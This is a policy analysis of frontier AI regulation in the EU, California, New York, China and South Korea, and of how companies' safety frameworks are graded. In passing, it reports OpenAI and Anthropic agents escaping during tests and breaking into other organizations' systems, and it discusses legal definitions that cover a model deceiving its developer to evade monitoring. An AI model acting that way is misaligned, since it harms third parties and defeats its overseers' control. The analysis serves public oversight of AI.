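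On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents broke into other organizations' systems. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

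In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

A case against either company would first have to establish that the Act applies to the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how broadly the Act applies. According to Stanciuc, the Commission might argue that the incidents were failures of risk assessment during internal research.

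There are decent arguments both for and against applying the exemption. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent running commands on another company's servers is in the real world. But the exception for real-world testing was written for planned trials outside the laboratory and may not fit an accidental escape. OpenAI's case is also mixed because one of the two models involved was already on sale. If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, the EU has no authority over the stage where the worst incidents of 2026 began.

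### California and New York

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The two laws share most of their definitions and much of their wording.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
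| Training compute | Above 10^25 operations, or by designation | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Revenue needed for the full duties | None | Over $500 million in the previous year | Over $500 million in the previous year |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having good reason to believe it happened |
| If people are in imminent danger | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
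| Highest penalty | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In both states, the compute total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that covers its thresholds, safeguards, security, use of outside assessors and response to incidents. The framework must also cover risks from using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around the company's oversight. California requires the company to describe how it "approaches" these matters, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which leaves less room for vague promises.

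A large developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the day it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's risk assessments. Normally every three months, the developer must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the public cannot obtain. Smaller developers of frontier models need to publish only basic facts, such as a model's intended uses. Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

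California also protects staff who report dangers. A developer may not stop employees responsible for handling safety incidents from reporting dangers to the Attorney General, or punish them for doing so. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report and update them monthly on any investigation. These protections don't cover contractors or most other employees.

New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew it every two years. The statement names the company's owners and contacts. A company that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). Developers also share the cost of the new office that administers the act, which gives it funding outside the state's general budget.

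Both laws define incidents narrowly. A company must report a theft of weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The only other reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring or controls, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

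Under these definitions, OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in to California. The agents injured nobody, and OpenAI could argue that they got past its network controls without deceiving the company. If a criminal group stole a model's weights, the theft would not be reportable until someone was hurt, which could take months. The legislature wrote a broader definition, which includes property damage, for SB 53's chapter on employees.

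In both states, only the Attorney General can sue over a breach of the framework rules. Such a case might resemble the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI called its own framework's wording ambiguous. Before SB 53, a dispute like that could damage only a company's reputation. Now a court could be asked to interpret the framework, and a company may benefit from having worded it loosely.

### Federal law and the states

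The main threat to the state laws is federal. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). An executive order can't undo a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the law with a federal one, which is known as pre-emption, or a court would have to strike it down. New York finished its law three months after the order, and in June 2026 CSIS still described pre-emption as a federal goal.

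SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it lets California accept compliance with a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. Pre-emption would therefore do little harm if Congress replaced the state laws with comparable rules, but a great deal of harm if Congress removed them without a replacement.

Proposals for federal review have gone further than the state laws. Mills reports that in September 2026 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A company fined at the maximum rate would exceed California's limit for a single violation on the fifth day.

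Another proposal would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate every frontier model before release. The center already tests models under voluntary agreements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that under this plan the center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. An understaffed center would then delay releases without learning much about the models. A compulsory test would still give the government its own evidence, which no state law does.

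The federal government has other ways to intervene. The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 was far more powerful than anything in SB 53, but it wasn't based on a published threshold, so no company could have prepared for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue last year plans a model that will take 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 is above both limits, but pretraining alone is below California's, so a company that counted only pretraining would wrongly conclude that California's law did not apply. During internal testing, the company finds that the model gives expert-level help with biological weapons. It plans to release the model three months later.

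The table shows what it must do, assuming it has signed the EU's Code.

| Event | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| The company knows the run will pass the limit | Notify the Commission within two weeks; complete a framework within four weeks of notifying, and send it to the AI Office within five business days | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Staff use the model internally | Keep assessing risk at points set in the framework | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
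| Tests find the dangerous ability | Analyze the risk, add safeguards, and go on only if the remaining risk is acceptable | Do whatever its own framework requires |
| The company changes its framework | Send the new version within five business days | Publish a material change, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Release | Send the Model Report by release day | Publish a transparency report by release day |
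| The released model helps someone break into a company's servers | Report a serious breach within five days | Report within 15 days, but only if it meets the narrow definition |

Neither California nor the EU sets a deadline for reporting the discovery itself. California would learn of it from the next quarterly summary, if the company had assessed the risk from internal use. The EU would learn of it from the Model Report. Officials might therefore not find out that a model can help build a weapon until around the day it goes on sale. Requiring companies to tell a regulator within about a week of a model crossing a threshold would place almost no burden on them and would give governments time to react.

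The two systems also differ on the last decision in the example. If the risk is still high after the company applies its safeguards, the EU's rules forbid release, while California's forbid it only if the company's own framework does.

From January 2027, the company would also have to file its disclosure statement in New York and report incidents there within 72 hours. It will probably report incidents to every regulator by the shortest deadline, since a company that has told one regulator about an incident gains little by keeping it from another.

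### China and South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's rules in outline. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system to manage safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. A decree defines these models partly by the same threshold California uses, 10^26 operations. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any.

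China regulates public AI services more than the models behind them. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. This approval process can stop a release, which California's law cannot, but it grew out of concern about content rather than catastrophic risk. The measures don't apply to a company that develops and uses a model without offering it to the public in China, so they don't cover dangers from internal use. A government-backed governance framework from September 2025 does discuss loss of control over AI and the use of AI to help with weapons, but it is nonbinding guidance.

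### One document or two

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for their legal duties, while Google publishes one framework. Anthropic's is the Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to match its practices to SB 53 and the EU's Code, according to Enterprise DNA's *OpenAI Publishes Governance Framework as AI Regulation Bites*.

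In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gives two reasons for not expanding the policy to cover every legal obligation. It wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and its definition of "catastrophic risk" is much narrower than the one in SB 53, which covers an incident that seriously injures 51 people. OpenAI's approach to manipulation has a similar mismatch with the EU's Code.

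Researchers at GovAI think the separation was unnecessary. In Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a GovAI staff member tentatively welcomes Google's decision to keep a single document. Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, note that Anthropic's Risk Reports seem to contain broadly what California and the EU expect companies to report, which suggests one set of documents could serve both purposes.

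The separation matters most for enforcement. SB 53 penalizes a company that doesn't follow "its own frontier AI framework". If that means only the compliance document, Anthropic could break a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy without breaking the law. The Attorney General might reply that the law defines a framework as any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy fits this definition fairly well. The ban on misleading statements also covers everything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, in any document. But a promise the company later breaks was not necessarily a false statement, particularly if the company meant to keep it at the time.

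A single document also has a drawback, because when every sentence is enforceable, lawyers will want to remove the ambitious ones. That might explain why Google's framework is vague about who makes decisions, though its first version was loose well before any of these laws existed. A company can defend having two documents if the voluntary one promises more than the legal one and it explains how they differ, but this is much harder if it presents the stronger promises to the public and the weaker ones to the regulator.

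### Does the law strengthen the frameworks or freeze them?

Supporters of SB 53 can point to gains in disclosure. Whether the law applies depends on the amount of compute, so a company can't delay a report by calling a model experimental, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or avoid one just by saying the model isn't a frontier model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. The law also covers companies that never chose to write a framework. If a company drops a promise from the framework the law requires, it must now publish the change and justify it.

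Critics can reply that the law requires developers to justify a change but doesn't require the justification to be good. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause. Under the law, it could have made the same change in a compliance framework as long as it published its reasons within 30 days. The law also gives careful companies a reason to promise less, because doing so lowers their risk of prosecution.

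The penalties don't do much to offset this. For the company in the worked example, a $1 million fine is about four and a half hours of revenue. If delaying a release for one day costs more than $1 million, the fine alone isn't enough to make it wait. The EU's maximum fine for the same company would be $60 million, or about 11 days of revenue, which is large enough to affect the decision. Bad publicity and the loss of government contracts might deter a company more than either fine.

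Critics are mostly right that the California and New York laws do little to raise the level of safety, and supporters are right that they improve disclosure. The laws raised the minimum for companies that published little, but they don't require much more of the companies whose practices the states copied. That could change, because California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year from 2027, and New York's new office can write rules. But neither state has given an official the job of deciding whether a company's thresholds and safeguards are good enough.

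Anthropic says the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably to have third parties judge whether each developer's safety arguments are adequate. The EU's AI Office comes closest to filling that role. Its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic would show whether it can overrule a company's own view of acceptable risk or only penalize missing paperwork.

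## How to judge a framework

No regulator has yet ruled on whether a company's thresholds and safeguards are good enough, so customers, investors and officials have to judge frameworks themselves. Several groups have compared or graded the frameworks, and their results are useful to readers who know what each group measured.

### What twelve policies contain

The simplest comparison dates from December 2025. METR listed nine elements and counted how many of twelve companies' policies included each one.

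| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards for deployment | 12 |
| Accountability measures | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Full elicitation during tests | 7 |

Companies most often left out a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not make this commitment, so low test scores from them offer little reassurance. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI set no conditions for halting development.

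A count like this gives a passing mention the same weight as a firm promise. All twelve policies had something on accountability, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that seven of the same twelve companies had written nothing about internal audits of their risk management. The researchers did the study for SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit.

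### Frameworks beyond the three main companies

Meta replaced its framework in April 2026 and published the new one alongside a safety report on its Muse Spark model (Meta, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, 2026). The old framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the new one, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also covers loss of control.

Meta also widened its highest threshold, Critical, which used to cover only models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine companies, a model is now also Critical if continuing to develop it could "substantially contribute" to one. This is an improvement because Meta can no longer discount the danger of developing a model just because a rival's model is equally dangerous. But the scorecard's reviewers thought Meta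 had weakened its commitment to pause, and criticized it for not disclosing its thresholds.

xAI has rewritten its framework three times since a draft in February 2025. The draft included specific capability thresholds, and the company's Grok 4 model exceeded the ones for cyberattacks when it came out in July. The next version, in August, left those thresholds out, as Stelling and colleagues point out. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test xAI's safeguards. In that version xAI (2025) described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

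The later rewrites seem timed to legal deadlines. xAI (2025) issued a framework on 31 December, the day before California's law took effect, and said the framework complied with that law. A version from xAI (2026) cites the EU's Code of Practice and is dated 30 June, about a month before the EU could start enforcing its rules.

Microsoft and Amazon have the administrative strengths of large, established companies. Microsoft makes named senior executives responsible for risks, retests its models at least every six months and includes the framework in its internal audits. Amazon describes its security over nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards, but is much less specific about what happens when a model crosses a threshold. It promises only that the development team "will apply appropriate safeguards".

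The Future of Life Institute found no published frameworks from the leading Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Z.ai had promised one in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai. All three have signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese state research institute. The commitments call for each company to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but we can't tell from a signature which baselines a company chose. Neither the Future of Life Institute nor SaferAI graded Moonshot AI, whose open-weight model found the same simple software flaws as Fable 5.

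### How the graders work

Stelling and colleagues scored the text of each framework against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them, and governance. A company gets 0 percent on a criterion it never mentions and 100 percent if it meets the criterion fully. Phrases such as "we may consider" score lower than firm promises.

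The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, assesses companies on much more than their frameworks. For its July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded companies in six areas, using 37 indicators that included test results, safety incidents and the treatment of whistleblowers. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

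In the table, the first column of results comes from SaferAI's study and the other two from the institute's index.

| Company | Framework score, 2025 | Framework grade, 2026 | Overall score out of 4.3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | C- | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
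| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | – | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 |

The best of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study earned only about a third of the marks, but Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no AI company was likely to meet yet. A more informative figure is 54 percent, which a company would score if it copied the best clause any of the twelve had written on each point. That is three times the median of 18 percent.

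A company that copied other companies' practices would score 75 percent on governance, compared with a median of 20 percent. Most companies could therefore improve their governance now by adopting the audits and risk committees that others already have. On risk analysis, copying would bring a company only to 39 percent, so nobody seems to have worked out how to analyze the risks well.

Small differences in these scores mean little. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point, and only because it did much better on governance. Without governance, OpenAI leads 33 percent to 29 percent, and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, falls from third to fifth. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, a conflict of interest that the study discloses.

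The institute's index has other weaknesses. Two of its 37 indicators are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could manage its models carefully without doing either. The grading sheets also list xAI's August 2025 framework, which xAI had replaced five months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. The institute drew on SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, so its results are not fully independent confirmation of SaferAI's.

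In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI proposed a third grading system, a rubric of seven criteria each graded from A to F, but it has no published results. Stelling and colleagues argue that broad criteria such as robustness don't specify which practices would satisfy them. A detailed checklist helps graders agree, but it also makes it easier for a company to earn marks by mentioning the right things. SaferAI's criteria mostly reward a company for describing a process, whether or not the process is any good.

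### Text and conduct

The graders disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta partly because SaferAI scored only what companies had written. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead because Meta described its threat scenarios and its monitoring after release more explicitly, while Google used phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". The institute also considered Google's research and testing, and placed Google well ahead of Meta.

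A score based on a framework's text can be badly wrong if the company doesn't do what it wrote. SaferAI gave xAI 75 percent for its commitment to disclose risks publicly, one of the highest marks on that criterion, although xAI had released Grok 4 about six weeks before publishing its model card. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and mention Grok 4 as an example. A score can also be too low, since a company may do more than it publicly promises.

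A company's conduct can reveal things that no framework would. OpenAI indicated in its answers to the Future of Life Institute that outside testing had finished only after broad internal use, which is too late for a danger that begins inside the company. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing model weights, which matters far more for catastrophic risk.

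Scores also go out of date. Anthropic earned 100 percent for setting its testing schedule by both elapsed time and growth in compute, but it dropped that schedule in February 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so anyone citing a score should check which version of the framework it describes.

Comparing a framework with its previous version also helps. Google's second version named three internal councils to oversee decisions, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. The third version, from September 2025, replaced the councils with an "appropriate governance function" and the figure with "historical rates". Google may have had good reasons, but Stelling and colleagues point out that readers can't tell learning from backsliding when a company doesn't explain its changes.

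### Should a framework start from a tolerable risk?

Siméon Campos, a co-author of SaferAI's study, argues that responsible scaling policies fall short of ordinary risk management. In other dangerous industries, an organization first states how much risk it will tolerate, then works out which precautions would keep the risk below that level. AI companies instead identify dangerous abilities and match them with safeguards, without stating how much remaining risk they will tolerate.

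A stated tolerance is a risk threshold of the kind Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung described. One example in SaferAI's study is a less than 1 percent chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage.

In the earlier invented biological example, a model with safeguards added 0.024 successful attacks a year, or about one in 40 years. A company that promises only "acceptable" risk could release this model, but one that had promised no more than one attack in 100 years would first have to cut the failure rate of its safeguards from 5 percent to 1.5 percent. The 0.4 attacks a year expected without safeguards would then fall to 0.006, and leaked weights would add 0.004, for a total of 0.01.

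None of the twelve companies has worked out its safeguards this way. OpenAI and xAI state how large a harm they consider severe or catastrophic (for xAI, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage), but neither sets a maximum probability for such harm. No company scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

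A company can decide how much risk to accept without measuring it, so it can state a tolerance even if, as companies may object, nobody can estimate these probabilities well. Poor estimates are still a good reason to doubt any company that says it has met its tolerance. A stronger objection is that aviation and nuclear engineers learned from decades of accidents which precautions work, and AI companies have no comparable record. A company could also choose a lenient limit, or adjust its estimates until they fall within it.

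A stated risk tolerance would be an improvement, though it would not settle whether a model is safe enough. At present, an outsider who objects to a release can't tell whether the company sees the facts differently or is willing to accept more deaths.

Coggins and colleagues made a narrower criticism in 2025, finding that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from that year doesn't guarantee any particular safeguard. The framework's text supports this finding. OpenAI requires "robust and effective safeguards" for a model rated High, but it describes specific measures only as potential ones, and its leaders decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

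A fixed list would soon have been out of date, but OpenAI could have guaranteed a result without prescribing the method. For example, it could have promised that its safeguards would withstand a set number of hours of attack by an outside team. OpenAI did protect Astra, but its framework would probably have allowed it to do much less.

### Were these policies ever a form of pause?

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic took the opposite view in his 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, which presented these policies as the practical way to pause. This works only if the tests detect the danger, the company stops when the results require it, and enough other developers do the same.

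Tests have worked better for some dangers than for others. Their results were clear on Astra's hacking ability but not on Anthropic's threshold for automated research, where a pause might matter most.

Companies have been less willing to stop than the argument required. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models since then, so the policies are not meaningless. But outsiders can't rely on a company to hold back if the company can remove the requirement before it applies.

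Hubinger's case is strongest on adoption. Twelve companies wrote frameworks, and it is hard to imagine them all agreeing to an unconditional pause. However, they mostly adopted the testing and the safeguards. Four of the twelve policies still had no condition for halting development in 2025, and the California and New York laws require companies to publish a framework but don't set any point at which they must stop.

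Hubinger was therefore right that companies would accept a conditional rule, but the rule has so far been a weak substitute for a pause. Campos's proposal would not have prevented this, because a company can rewrite a stated risk tolerance as easily as a promise to stop. But it would have made the retreat easier to see, because a company that raised its limit from one attack in 100 years to one in 20 years could not plausibly call the change a clarification.

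### Questions to ask about any framework

These questions cover the points on which frameworks most often fail:

1. Could two testers with the same evidence agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold?
2. How much risk is the company willing to accept?
3. Which safeguards does each threshold require, and which attackers must they stop?
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, must the company stop, and does that include development as well as release?
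5. Who decides, and who can overrule them?
6. Who outside the company checks its work, and can they publish what they find?
7. Has the company kept its promises when doing so was expensive?

G42 is little known outside the industry, but its framework came third in SaferAI's study, which makes it a useful test. The table applies the first six questions to the framework.

| Question | What G42 wrote | Answer |
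|---|---|---|
| 1. Threshold | Helping "an individual with only introductory biology experience" to develop a biological weapon | Clear about who receives the help, but not about how much help counts |
| 2. Accepted risk | Novel weapons with "substantially greater potential for damage" | Gives neither a probability nor an amount of harm |
| 3. Safeguards | It should be "highly unlikely" that criminals, terrorists or state-sponsored groups could obtain the weights | Demanding on theft; detailed on misuse for only three of four levels |
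| 4. Stopping | Conditions for halting both deployment and development | Covers both, but the graders differ on how binding it is |
| 5. Decisions | A "Frontier AI Governance Board" made up of four senior managers | Says who is responsible, but the board consists entirely of managers |
| 6. Outside checks | "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework" | Firm on compliance; outside advice on safeguards only "as deemed appropriate" |

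On the fourth question, METR counts G42 among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. Stelling and colleagues gave G42 a score of no more than 25 percent for a clear, binding commitment to stop. Both assessments can be right, because METR recorded whether the conditions existed, while Stelling and colleagues judged how firm they were.

The audits are G42's most unusual promise, but an auditor can confirm that G42 followed its rules without judging whether they are strict enough. None of the twelve companies, including G42, promises to let outside testers publish their findings without interference. G42's thresholds also cover only biological threats and cyberattacks, so a model that automated AI research would not cross any of them.

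G42's security promise is stronger on paper than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard because it makes no exception for state-sponsored groups. But protecting against the most capable states would require RAND's highest security level, which RAND considered out of reach. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies behind the frontier may find ambitious policies easier to publish because they have not yet had to carry them out, which may explain G42's promise.

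A reader can't answer the seventh question from the framework. For G42, a reader can start by checking whether the annual audits have taken place and what they found. An audit costs much less than delaying a product, so a company that skips its audits is unlikely to hold back a model when its framework requires it.
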